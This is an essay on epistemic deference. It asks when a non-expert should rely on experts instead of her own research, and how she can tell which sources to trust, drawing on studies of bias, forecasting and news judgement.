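Suppose an untrained person working alone has a Brier score of 0.20, the score of a well-calibrated person who is 72% sure of each answer. The 10% improvement from training would lower it to 0.18, equivalent to being 76% sure and right 76% of the time. The 23% improvement from teamwork would lower it to about 0.15, equivalent to 81%. Both gains are worth having, though the one from teamwork is about twice as large.

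The project also put the best 2% of forecasters into teams together. They became about 50% more accurate than the year before, although people chosen for an exceptional year would normally do worse the next, as their luck runs out. The organisers didn't choose these people at random, so the gain mixes the effects of talent, motivation and skilled teammates.

The effect of keeping score is harder to judge because every forecaster in the tournament received scores, so there was no unscored group to compare them with. The calibration experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that scores help mainly at the beginning. Scoring probably also helped the teams by giving like-minded members a reason to care about being right rather than agreeing.

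In 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in the tournament came from less bias, better information and less random error. Their results suggest that training, teamwork and selection all worked mainly by reducing random error, although the training was designed to correct biases. This hardly matters to someone who wants accurate answers, but it makes the tournament weaker evidence about confirmation bias than it first appears.

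### How the evidence compares

The table compares the size of some of these effects with the average effect of training, converted to standard deviations where necessary.

| Method | Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Training against bias | 41 randomised trials | 0.26 |
| ACH, choosing the right tribe | 50 analysts | about 0.06 |
| Hiding biasing details from people | 205 people | 0.40 |
| Delaying biasing details | 202 people | about 0.08 |

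The estimated effect of hiding details ranges from 0.14 to 0.68, so it could be smaller or larger than the effect of training. It also comes from a single experiment, although the medical trials support it. There is much more evidence on training, but Swaryandini and colleagues found shortcomings in every trial they reviewed. Discussion had a larger effect than any of these, but that result comes from comparing groups with individuals on the four-card puzzle, which has a provable answer. Many small experiments support considering the opposite, but the newer ones on expert witnesses have been disappointing.

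Training can fail because people forget what they learned or don't see that it applies, while a procedure can fail because people don't follow it. Most of the analysts didn't follow ACH's central rule even on the day they learned it. The methods that worked best either took away the choice of whether to follow them, as blinding does, or involved other people who would notice a mistake.

When the egg eater reads alone, she has neither fixed procedures nor discussion to protect her. She can set some procedures for herself, but she can also drop them as soon as they become inconvenient, probably when she finds a study she dislikes. An hour of training would help her remember the procedures, and a friend who disagrees with her would make them harder to ignore.

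## Do these limits justify relying on experts instead of one's own research?

Someone who can't count on being fair, or on keeping to her own rules, could stop trying to settle the question herself and accept the answer of people who know more. Some philosophers argue that on many questions she should. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On a question that takes specialised knowledge, a layperson's own research is less likely to reach the truth than accepting what experts say.
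2. People should form their beliefs by whichever available route is more likely to reach the truth.
3. So on such questions, a layperson should accept what experts say.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or show that the argument doesn't cover the question at hand.

### The case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes many things without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. On most subjects he couldn't do the research, judge it, or in some cases even understand it. He argues that he has good reason to believe a claim if he has good reason to think someone else has the evidence. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

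Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and another 50 collecting data, and one group spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether an objection succeeds. He makes an exception when the layperson has reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

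Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares choosing between experts and one's own research to choosing between two measuring instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would pick the first, even if the second were her own eyes. Huemer argues that someone who researches a question on which the experts agree gains nothing if she reaches the same conclusion. If she disagrees with them, she is probably mistaken, and if she can't decide, she has probably missed a truth. When the experts are divided, he advises her to suspend judgement, because she is unlikely to settle what they couldn't.

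He also asks professors to imagine a student who has carefully studied a hard question in ethics and tells them his conclusion. Few of them would adopt it on the student's word. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough for the professors to trust, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

### What the evidence on bias adds

The experiments on bias support the first premise, but it would hold without them. Someone with no bias about whether eggs are harmful would still know far less about the research than a nutrition scientist does. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Do your own research!* (2022) that expertise is so narrow that even a specialist in one branch of neuroscience may be unable to judge claims in another.

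Experts are biased too, so bias alone would be a weak reason to defer to them. Their advantage comes mainly from knowing more and having other experts check their work.

The evidence on bias matters more if a person compromises by consulting the experts, doing her own research, and giving each its proper weight. Suppose the experts are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, she is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 56% of the questions, and the shared answer will be right 86% of the time. When they disagree, the experts will be right 73% of the time. If she weighs both properly, she will therefore always end up with the experts' answer, and her own research will change only how sure she should be of it.

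| What she does when she disagrees with the experts | Share of her answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Always accepts their answer | 80% |
| Keeps her own answer half the time | 70% |
| Always keeps her own answer | 60% |

Huemer objects to the compromise because he thinks people give their own impressions too much weight, and the earlier evidence supports him. People judged their own arguments more leniently than the same arguments presented as someone else's, and those with the largest bias blind spots took the least notice of advice. Her own view would deserve more weight if she knew something relevant that the experts didn't, such as what eggs do to her own cholesterol.

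### Understanding as a reason to think for oneself

Deferring can give someone a true belief without any grasp of why it is true. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) accepts that deferring is the most reliable way to get an answer, but objects to "mere deference", taking an expert's word without thinking about the question at all. In one of his examples, a logic student knows a rule is valid because her professor told her, but she understands why only when she later sees it for herself.

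Understanding also helps people handle new evidence. Another of Matheson's characters believes, on good authority, that butter is healthier than margarine. He then hears that certain studies were seriously flawed. Because he never learned which studies his source relied on, he can't tell whether the news should change his mind.

Matheson thinks that even failed attempts have value, because they can show people their limits and make them humbler. In many cases, the evidence is against this claim. Ballantyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which volunteers learned to diagnose patients from imperfect symptoms. They began cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Someone who misreads a study of eggs may also never find out, because no one marks their work as a teacher marks a logic student's.

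Levy thinks lay research puts knowledge at risk, but understanding is safer. He imagines someone whose research into the collapse of the World Trade Center leads her to a conspiracy theory. She may still understand better than most people how the official account fits together and why the buildings would have fallen if it were true. He cites a finding by Dan Kahan that people on the political right who don't think climate change is a serious problem tend to know more about its mechanisms than people who do.

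These examples are a reason not to treat understanding as a substitute for truth. The egg eater has to decide what to have for breakfast, and understanding the debate in detail won't help her if she reaches the wrong conclusion. Levy also admits that research may inflate people's sense of how much they understand, but he sees no reason to expect it to widen the gap between perceived and actual understanding, because people who do no research have the same illusion. The evidence on whether searching makes people overestimate their understanding is mixed, but it suggests he is too optimistic.

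### Exploring without trying to settle the question

Matheson proposes that people defer to experts for the answer and do their own research for understanding. Levy thinks this overlooks the danger that someone whose research seems to contradict the experts may stop deferring to them. He therefore recommends exploratory inquiry, in which people study a subject to understand it but don't expect to find out whether the experts are right.

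Levy's model is a school science class. A pupil who tests Hooke's law, which says how far a spring stretches under a given weight, often gets the wrong result. She concludes that she made a mistake, not that she has refuted the law. Levy wants laypeople to read about vaccines or climate change in the same way, expecting to find arguments they can't answer. He compares this to looking through a book of visual illusions.

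He describes this as engaging "dogmatically", which suggests that contrary findings should have no effect on one's confidence. But he also says that enough failures of enough different kinds can add up to evidence against the experts, which means each one must have some effect. Bayes' rule gives a consistent version of his view. Suppose the egg eater is 95% sure that the experts are right. Because she often misjudges what she reads, it will seem to contradict them 40% of the time even if they are right, and 60% of the time if they are wrong. One apparent contradiction should then lower her confidence only to 93%.

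Ten independent contradictions would lower her confidence to about 25%. But ten attempts by one person with the same gaps in her knowledge are far from independent, so she should lower her confidence much less. Levy suggests she should consult people with different skills and biases at this point.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people can read this way. In the experiments on false news stories, people who searched online often came to believe what they had been checking, and asking people to be objective has done little to reduce bias. The method also protects whatever view someone starts with. A member of an anti-vaccine forum could read the case for vaccines while expecting to be misled, and think he was following Levy's advice. Levy intends the method only for questions on which recognised experts have reached a view, so it can't help anyone who has chosen the wrong experts.

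### What "do your own research" demands

Ballantyne and colleagues trace the slogan "do your own research" as far back as Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who told his audience to believe nothing until they had proved it by their own research. They note that people often use the slogan to avoid an argument. For example, someone can hint that vaccines cause cancer, tell the listener to look into it, and never have to defend the claim.

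They also ask what it would take to follow the advice well. In their example, someone sees drops on her window and concludes that it is raining, but her neighbour's sprinkler often wets the same window. If she knows about the sprinkler, she is careless. If she doesn't, nobody can blame her, but she will still often be wrong. Competent research therefore has to reach the right answer often enough, and the researcher must have no reason to think her method is unsound.

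Researchers become competent through courses, exercises, equipment and criticism from others, which Ballantyne and colleagues call "scaffolding". Without it, more research can make things worse. For generations, amateurs have looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. A nineteenth-century mathematician proved that no such method exists, but some amateurs have spent decades working on solutions and trying to persuade professionals that the proof is wrong.

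Ballantyne and colleagues recommend "humble inquiry" rather than an end to independent research. People should ask whether they are competent to answer a question and then act on the answer, perhaps by deferring to experts or getting some training. But people judge their own competence badly. Asking about a specific skill may work better than asking about competence in general, since the egg eater, for example, can't easily mislead herself about whether she has ever studied statistics.

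They also argue that lay and professional research differ only in degree. This makes the case for deferring to experts weaker on some questions than on others. The egg eater can find out who paid for a study nearly as well as an expert can, but she can't judge whether it properly separated the effect of eggs from that of smoking.

### Laypeople who catch experts' mistakes

If everyone deferred, laypeople would never correct the experts. Levy gives examples of useful contributions from outsiders. AIDS activists learned the language of virology and used it to get more people with the disease included in research. Indigenous people may know things about land or medicinal plants that the recognised experts have missed. Even badly motivated critics of evolutionary theory probably helped by pointing to gaps that biologists then filled.

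Several of these people had knowledge or experience that the experts lacked, so the first premise doesn't apply to them. Their successes don't show that an ordinary reader is likely to find an error in published studies.

Levy also claims that relying on oneself usually works no better than relying on even an unreliable authority. That seems too strong. Soviet institutions promoted Trofim Lysenko's false theories of agriculture for political reasons, and a farmer who watched his own crops might well have done better than one who believed Lysenko. Huemer allows an exception for cases like this, but adds that the farmer needs more than evidence that experts can be biased. He also needs grounds for thinking that laypeople are less biased than the experts.

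Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, mentions another defence of independence, Matheson and Kirk Lougheed's suggestion that independent thinkers are more reliable as a group than people who defer to one another. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the remaining person, the group will be right 60% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, because they have all read the same misleading page or share a bias, an independent majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

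Even in the favourable case, each person should believe the majority's answer rather than her own. So this defence supports working out a view and telling other people about it, but not holding on to it. Philosophers usually call the virtue of balancing one's own thinking against other people's "intellectual autonomy". Levy wants them to call it "intellectual interdependence" instead, because he thinks the old name makes independence sound better than it usually is.

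### Deferring to the wrong authorities

Most people who accept that humans are changing the climate have never studied the evidence. Levy's *Bad Beliefs* (2022) argues that they formed their belief in much the same way as people who deny it. Both groups defer to sources they trust, and the deniers' sources happen to be unreliable. He thinks both respond rationally to the evidence they have, and that the deniers go wrong like a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered his map. His remedy is to improve people's surroundings rather than their reasoning, for example by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts.

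Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy's remedy but reject his claim about rationality. They argue that someone whose church teaches that the Earth is a few thousand years old knows that many people outside it disagree, and Levy hasn't explained why she should give so much more weight to her own side. They also use one of his examples against him, in which some nineteenth-century explorers relied heavily on what their own society knew but dismissed indigenous people's advice about food, which could have saved their lives.

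In another of their examples, a cult leader predicts the end of the world, the date passes, and he announces a new one. A follower doesn't need to know astronomy to see that he is changing his story because his prediction failed. Simpson and Handfield argue that if people never made such judgements, their societies would lose much of what they gain from learning from one another. Some people also have to decide which sources schools and newspapers should treat as reliable, and they can't do that by deferring uncritically.

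This is a convincing reply to the claim that it is rational for people to believe their own group's authorities because the group regards them as authorities. But the argument for deference doesn't depend on that claim. It is an argument for trusting the sources most likely to be right, and a podcaster who contradicts nearly all climate scientists isn't one of them. Levy's comparison is still a useful warning, though. People who are right about the climate usually got there by trusting good sources, which doesn't show that they reason better than people who are wrong.

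### Moral and political questions

Huemer applies his argument to abortion and gun control as well as to evolution. Hardwig is more cautious and limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence.

Many political disputes are partly about facts. Whether a gun law reduces deaths is a specialised question, so the case for relying on experts applies whenever they agree. How much freedom people should give up to prevent a death is a question of values, on which an expert in crime statistics has no special standing. The two can be hard to separate, because researchers have to decide how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. A panel that mainly fears missing a danger will warn people about eggs sooner than one that mainly fears a false alarm.

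A layperson gains little by deferring to specialists on political forecasts, since the specialists Tetlock studied did no better at them than well-read people from other fields.

On purely moral questions, the first premise is in doubt. Moral philosophers know the arguments better than most people and should be better at spotting a bad one, but nobody can check their conclusions against an agreed answer, as one can with a forecaster's. They also disagree, and when experts disagree, Huemer and Matheson advise suspending judgement. Matheson applies this to whether it is wrong to eat meat, but someone at dinner still has to eat the meat or leave it, and suspending judgement doesn't tell her which to do. Hardwig accepts that people who have to take a side when the experts are divided will do so on a basis that isn't rational.

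The second premise is also less plausible here. Some philosophers hold that people can't get moral knowledge from someone else's word. Alison Hills, whom Matheson quotes, argues that moral understanding requires grasping why something is wrong. A woman who thinks abortion is wrong only because a professor told her so seems to be missing something, even if the professor is right. Anand Vaidya's *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, a reply to Huemer, argues that the value of thinking critically about public policy lies in forming and using a "critical identity" as well as in reaching reliable answers.

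These are good reasons to think moral questions through. But they don't show that the conclusions are likely to be true, and most of the experiments in which people judged evidence by whether it suited them were about politics. So when thoughtful people disagree on a moral question, there may be nobody to defer to, but there is still good reason not to be very sure.

### Outside constraints

Expert advice doesn't help people who don't think they need it. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Ahlstrom-Vij argues that because people overrate their own reasoning, they can see why others should take advice and use aids, but not why they should do so themselves. He concludes that it is sometimes justified to interfere with a person's inquiry, without asking her first, to make her beliefs more accurate. Simpson and Handfield mention the standard example, the rules of evidence in trials, which keep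 some material from jurors because they would probably misinterpret it.

The evidence supports part of this. The bias blind spot fits his account of why people don't seek help, and hiding information has worked better than asking people to use it fairly. But people don't always refuse help, since nearly all the business students in Paris signed up for the free training against bias.

Ahlstrom-Vij also raises a problem for the second premise. In *Esoteric Reliabilism*, he cites evidence that people who try to form reliable beliefs become overconfident and second-guess simple methods that outperform their own judgement. If so, the premise may be true but still be poor advice, because people who follow it will keep overruling the more reliable route.

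It is harder to decide who should do the constraining. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* argues that interfering with someone's inquiry is justified only if the person interfering knows unusually well what is true, which most would-be paternalists don't. Overconfidence affects them too. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, adds that paternalists have to explain why better beliefs are worth the interference. If the reason is the person's wellbeing, the proposal looks like ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence.

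Constraints are easier to justify when people accept them in advance, as scientists do when they submit a registered report. These constraints also improve the experts' work, which makes the first premise more likely to be true. The egg eater benefits from the better studies without anyone interfering with her reading.

### How far to defer

Suppose she is 80% sure that daily eggs are harmless, and an expert panel then concludes that they are harmful. She thinks the panel is nine times as likely to conclude this if it is true as if it is false. If she defers fully, she sets her own opinion aside, starts from even odds, and ends up 10% sure that eggs are harmless. If she treats the panel's conclusion as strong evidence and combines it with her earlier opinion, her odds that eggs are harmless fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a 31% chance.

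How much she should defer to the panel depends on where her 80% came from. If it came from articles about studies the panel has also read, she should defer fully, because combining her estimate with the panel's would count those studies twice. If it came partly from something the panel couldn't have known, such as her own test results, she should combine that part with the panel's conclusion.

In either case, the research most worth doing is finding out whom to trust. Levy calls this "shallow research", by which he means reading reliable sources written for non-experts. In his example, someone who comes across a Holocaust denier's claims doesn't need to search the German archives. She can read a book by a recognised historian and find out which of the two has the support of other historians.

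Hardwig points out that this doesn't free anyone from relying on experts. A patient who wants to know whether a heart specialist is any good will ask other doctors. She still defers, but to several people who can each notice something the others missed.

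## Can a non-expert tell which sources to trust?

Deferring helps only if one defers to the right people. Suppose the egg eater finds a cardiologist who warns against daily eggs and a podcaster who recommends them. She has to choose between them using the same judgement she had reason to distrust. If she judges studies less critically when they suit her, she may do the same with experts.

### How well she has to choose

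This is a problem for deference only if she chooses badly enough. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a good source is right 90% of the time, a bad source 40% and her own research 60%. If *p* is the chance that she picks the good source, then:

share of right answers = 0.9 × *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*)

This is more than 60% whenever *p* is more than 40%. She could toss a coin between the two sources and still do better than by researching the question herself (65% against 60%). For other numbers, the chance she needs is:

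threshold = (own accuracy − bad source's accuracy) / (good source's accuracy − bad source's accuracy)

The table shows the threshold when the good source is right 90% of the time.

| Her own accuracy | Bad source right 20% of the time | Bad source right 40% | Bad source right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 71% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 75% |

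A non-expert needs hardly any skill at choosing sources to do better by relying on them for a specialised question, where her own research is little better than guessing, but she has to be a very good judge of sources when she can mostly work out the answer herself. She also needs more skill when the bad source is worse, such as a website that attracts readers by contradicting doctors. Choosing a source by coin toss works only if half the sources in front of her are good, which isn't so in a data void, where searches turn up little reliable information.

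Instead of tossing a coin, though, people may simply believe whichever source agrees with them. Suppose she researches each question, then consults one good source and one bad one without knowing which is which, and that her mistakes and theirs are all unrelated. The sources will contradict each other on 58% of questions. If she sides with the one that agrees with her, she will be right on 60% of those, the same as if she had consulted nobody. She gains only on the other 42%, where the sources agree and are right 86% of the time.

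| How she chooses | Share of her answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Always finds the good source | 90% |
| Finds the good source 70% of the time, whatever it says | 75% |
| Believes the source that agrees with her | 71% |
| Tosses a coin | 65% |
| Uses only her own research | 60% |

Choosing a source that agrees with her will also make her surer of her answer, because she now has an expert on her side. The table leaves out this drawback.

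### Checking the experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives a more detailed checklist covering expertise, honesty, willingness to answer critics, and whether the trustworthy experts agree. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can use it. Some of these tests could be much easier than others to bend toward an answer the novice already favours.

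The way experts argue is among the signs of trustworthiness that are easiest to distort. Goldman accepts that novices usually can't judge an expert's evidence, but thinks they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. He warns that a quick, smooth reply may only be a sign of good coaching. Anderson proposes a similar test, with the example of someone who rejects evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the critic repeats that there are none. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can still see that he hasn't answered. But if he had falsely said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed the test. A layperson who is on his side may also read only his half of the exchange.

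Bias has less effect on how people judge credentials, because whether a scientist publishes research on heart disease doesn't depend on what the egg eater hopes to hear. Anderson ranks people from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers in the field and its leaders. She applies this to the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed that 31,072 people had signed it to reject the scientific consensus on global warming. Only 3,697 of them claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signers who claimed a PhD in climate science and found one active researcher. But credentials don't help when disagreeing experts both have them, or when the whole field is weak. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had far less expertise than their qualifications suggested.

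Anyone can look up an expert's interests, and they matter. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. The weakness of this test is that people may apply it to only one side.

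Anderson's tests of honesty have the same weakness. She counts misleading statements against an expert, and in her view climate scientists pass because they investigate accusations and correct their errors. But people who rejected climate science thought emails stolen from the University of East Anglia showed the scientists deceiving the public, so they could have applied her checklist and failed the scientists.

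Goldman thinks track records may be a non-expert's best evidence of whom to trust. A non-expert can't work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't repair an engine can tell whether a mechanic has.

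Checking a few of a source's past answers can tell a non-expert a lot about whether to trust it. Suppose the egg eater thinks a source is equally likely to be the good one (right 90% of the time) or the bad one (right 40% of the time), and finds that it got four of five past questions right. Each right answer is 2.25 times as likely from the good source, and the wrong one is six times as likely from the bad source. Her odds that it is good rise from even to 2.25⁴/6, or about 4.3 to 1. That is a probability of 81%, about twice the 40% she needs. The questions have to be hard, since she learns nothing from an answer that both sources would get right.

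Track records leave less room for bias than the other tests, although a fan can still forget or excuse an expert's mistakes. But track records are often unavailable. Goldman points out that a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and nobody finds out whether a nutritionist's advice about one person's breakfast was right. He suggests starting with experts whose records people can check, then extending trust to those whom these experts train or vouch for.

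To show that her checklist works, Anderson applied it to global warming, using a Google search and the Wikipedia articles it led to. She found the answer easily, but she already knew a great deal about the dispute, so this doesn't show that a sceptic with a high-school education would have reached the same answer. She also reports polls in which the share of Americans who thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated rose from 30% in 2006 to 48% in 2010. She concludes that people can judge experts but are often not disposed to. People who start with the wrong answer need the checklist most and are also the most likely to misapply it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and gives reasons to doubt that novices who try to choose between conflicting experts will reliably end up with a better justified view.

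### Judging experts by their conclusions

The best-known evidence of bias in choosing experts is *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman. Americans saw a scientist's photograph, his impressive academic credentials and a passage giving his position on a risk such as climate change. The researchers varied his position at random and asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The table gives the share who agreed, as Anderson reports it.

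| What the scientist said about climate change | People who value equality and collective action | People who value hierarchy and individual freedom |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | 89% | 23% |
| The risk is low | 51% | 86% |

The scientist's credentials were equally strong whatever he said, so the difference must come from his conclusion. But the difference isn't necessarily wishful thinking, since it can be as reasonable to doubt a scientist whose conclusion is surprising as to doubt a study with a surprising result.

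How much doubt is reasonable depends on how sure someone already is. Suppose a participant is 90% sure that the risk is low, and the credentials make her 90% sure that the man is a real expert. Real experts are right 90% of the time and impostors half the time. After he says that the risk is high, she should still be 76% sure that he is a real expert. For that figure to drop to about 26%, she would have to be 99% sure of her own view and believe that real experts are right 99% of the time. Few people have good grounds for that much certainty about climate change, so either the participants were far too certain or something besides their priors affected their judgments. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers couldn't assign people's beliefs at random.

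Whatever its cause, this pattern matters most when people go on to count experts. Suppose someone who values hierarchy and individual freedom hears from 100 scientists and accepts as experts 23% of those who say the risk is high and 86% of those who say it is low.

| Scientists who say the risk is high | Experts she counts on that side | Experts she counts on the other side | How the split looks to her |
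|---|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 22 | 3 | 90% say high |
| 80 of 100 | 18 | 17 | 52% say high |
| 50 of 100 | 12 | 43 | 21% say high |

Near-unanimity survives even this much bias if she hears from scientists in proportion to their numbers. Someone who follows the news may not. Journalists often balance a mainstream scientist with a dissenter, which puts her in the bottom row of the table whatever scientists think. Anderson cites an analysis in which nearly 60% of climate articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether climate change was happening or why, compared with 9% in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland.

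This fits another result by Kahan and his colleagues. People in the two groups were about equally willing to defer to scientists, but they disagreed about what most scientists thought. Those who valued hierarchy and individual freedom were far less likely to believe that scientists agreed about global warming.

### When agreement among experts counts

A non-expert can look up a published count of expert opinion instead of doing the counting herself. Anderson recommends looking at reviews of the research literature, surveys of experts, and statements by bodies such as national academies of science. In one survey she cites, 97% of climatologists who were actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause of warming. Where there is no consensus, she advises suspending judgement, as Huemer does.

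Agreement is strong evidence only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is. To put this in terms of Bayes' rule, suppose expert X endorses a claim and then expert Y endorses it too. Then:

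likelihood ratio for both = likelihood ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both chances are 100% and the fraction is 1. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, so long as he is no more likely to do so when X is right. The table shows what Y adds when X and Y are each right 90% of the time and the egg eater starts from even odds.

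| How Y reached his view | Odds after hearing both | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on his own | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| Copied X half the time, and otherwise judged for himself | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Always copies X | 9 to 1 | 90% |

So a small group of experts can outweigh a large one. Three experts who formed their opinions separately provide odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, while 30 who all took their opinion from one leader provide only 9 to 1. Goldman says he wouldn't expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

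Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can add evidence if the follower is selective about whom to follow. For example, a doctor who follows a panel's advice because it has served her patients well for 20 years would probably have stopped if the panel were often wrong, so her agreement is some evidence that it is right. Goldman could answer that she isn't a blind follower, since she is more likely to agree with the panel when it deserves it.

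A layperson rarely knows how independent experts are of one another. Goldman thinks it would be a mistake to assume full independence, because people in one field tend to learn from the same leaders, but he thinks scientists criticise one another enough to justify assuming some. A layperson can look for signs of independence, such as research groups in different countries that used different data and funders.

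Experts who seem independent can agree and still be wrong if their whole field shares a bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate their results to outsiders, and novices would struggle to detect this. Political pressure can bias a field too, as it did with Lysenko's biology. The level of agreement also depends on who counts as an expert. Homeopaths largely agree that homeopathy works, so someone who treats them as the experts will find a consensus. It is safer to count everyone who has tested the treatments, whatever they concluded.

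### How well people judge the news

The most extensive evidence that ordinary people can tell good information from bad comes from experiments on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pools 67 articles covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. In most of the experiments, people rated the accuracy of true headlines and of false ones that fact-checkers had debunked.

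People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12), so a randomly chosen rating of a true story would be higher than one of a false story nearly 80% of the time. In the studies that provided individual answers, 80% of participants gave true news a higher average accuracy rating than false news.

They also made more mistakes by doubting true stories than by believing false ones (*d* = 0.32). Pfänder and Altay think this matters because most news is true. If someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones, and doubts 20% of the true ones but believes 40% of the false ones, she will doubt 19 true stories and believe two false ones.

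People told true stories from false ones equally well whichever political side the stories suited, but they rated stories that suited the other side as less accurate, whether true or false. They showed no clear tendency to be too trusting of stories that suited their own side. If people treat experts the same way, the egg eater is more likely to dismiss a good source that worries her than to trust a bad one that reassures her, though either mistake could leave her with the same wrong answer.

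The results are less encouraging for fresh news. Fact-checkers choose which false stories to debunk, and these may be easier to spot than most. In three of the papers, participants instead judged headlines soon after they were taken straight from news outlets. These 10,170 Americans were worse at telling true from false, and were too trusting rather than too sceptical. People doing their own research are often in the same position, because nobody has yet fact-checked the claims they find.

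These experiments also tested how well people judge claims, not how well they choose sources. People judged stories no better in studies that showed them the source than in studies that didn't. However, Pfänder and Altay cite research from the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in different news outlets closely matched fact-checkers' ratings of them. That is more direct evidence that people can choose sources well, but the public's average can be accurate even when many individuals aren't.

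### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website by looking it up on other sites, a method called lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the method after watching fact-checkers at work. They found that the fact-checkers hardly looked at the article itself and spotted misleading pages faster and more accurately than people who studied the page carefully.

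People can learn to judge which sources to trust, at least for a while. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to judge sources. The average effect was 0.42 (*g*), larger than the 0.26 for training against bias, and lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches compared. But results varied widely, and Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If the effects follow a normal curve, roughly one programme in seven would have no benefit or make people worse at judging sources.

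*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports one of the more realistic trials, which took place in ordinary classrooms across an urban school district. The study randomly assigned groups of students, rather than individuals, to learn lateral reading or not. Students practised on real websites, and those who learned the method improved significantly at judging whether online material was credible.

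A trial with adults had weaker results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a representative sample of 2,666 German adults. Some learned lateral reading and others learned to search for information about the specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling trustworthy material from untrustworthy, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, including the control group, and the trained groups no longer did detectably better than the control group. The control group's improvement suggests that practice with the test helped everyone.

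In the German trial, lateral reading lowered people's trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for the claim raised their trust in trustworthy ones. If people's main error is doubting good information, the second effect may be more useful. However, Aslett and colleagues found that untrained searchers often came to believe false stories.

Lateral reading still requires trusting somebody. Fendt and colleagues describe it as judging a source mainly by third parties' verdicts, so the egg eater who looks up a podcaster has to decide whether to believe the newspaper that criticises him. She can also pick the verdict she likes. But she can find out who pays for the podcast, and she probably cares less about that than about whether she can keep eating eggs.

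She could reduce the temptation further by choosing her source before she knows its answer, just as she could rate a study's methods before seeing the result. She might choose which health organisation to trust on diet based on its members, funding and record on other questions, and only then look up what it says about eggs. Participants in the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues couldn't do this, because they learned the scientist's position along with his credentials. She could still switch to another organisation because she dislikes the answer, but she would know that this was her reason.
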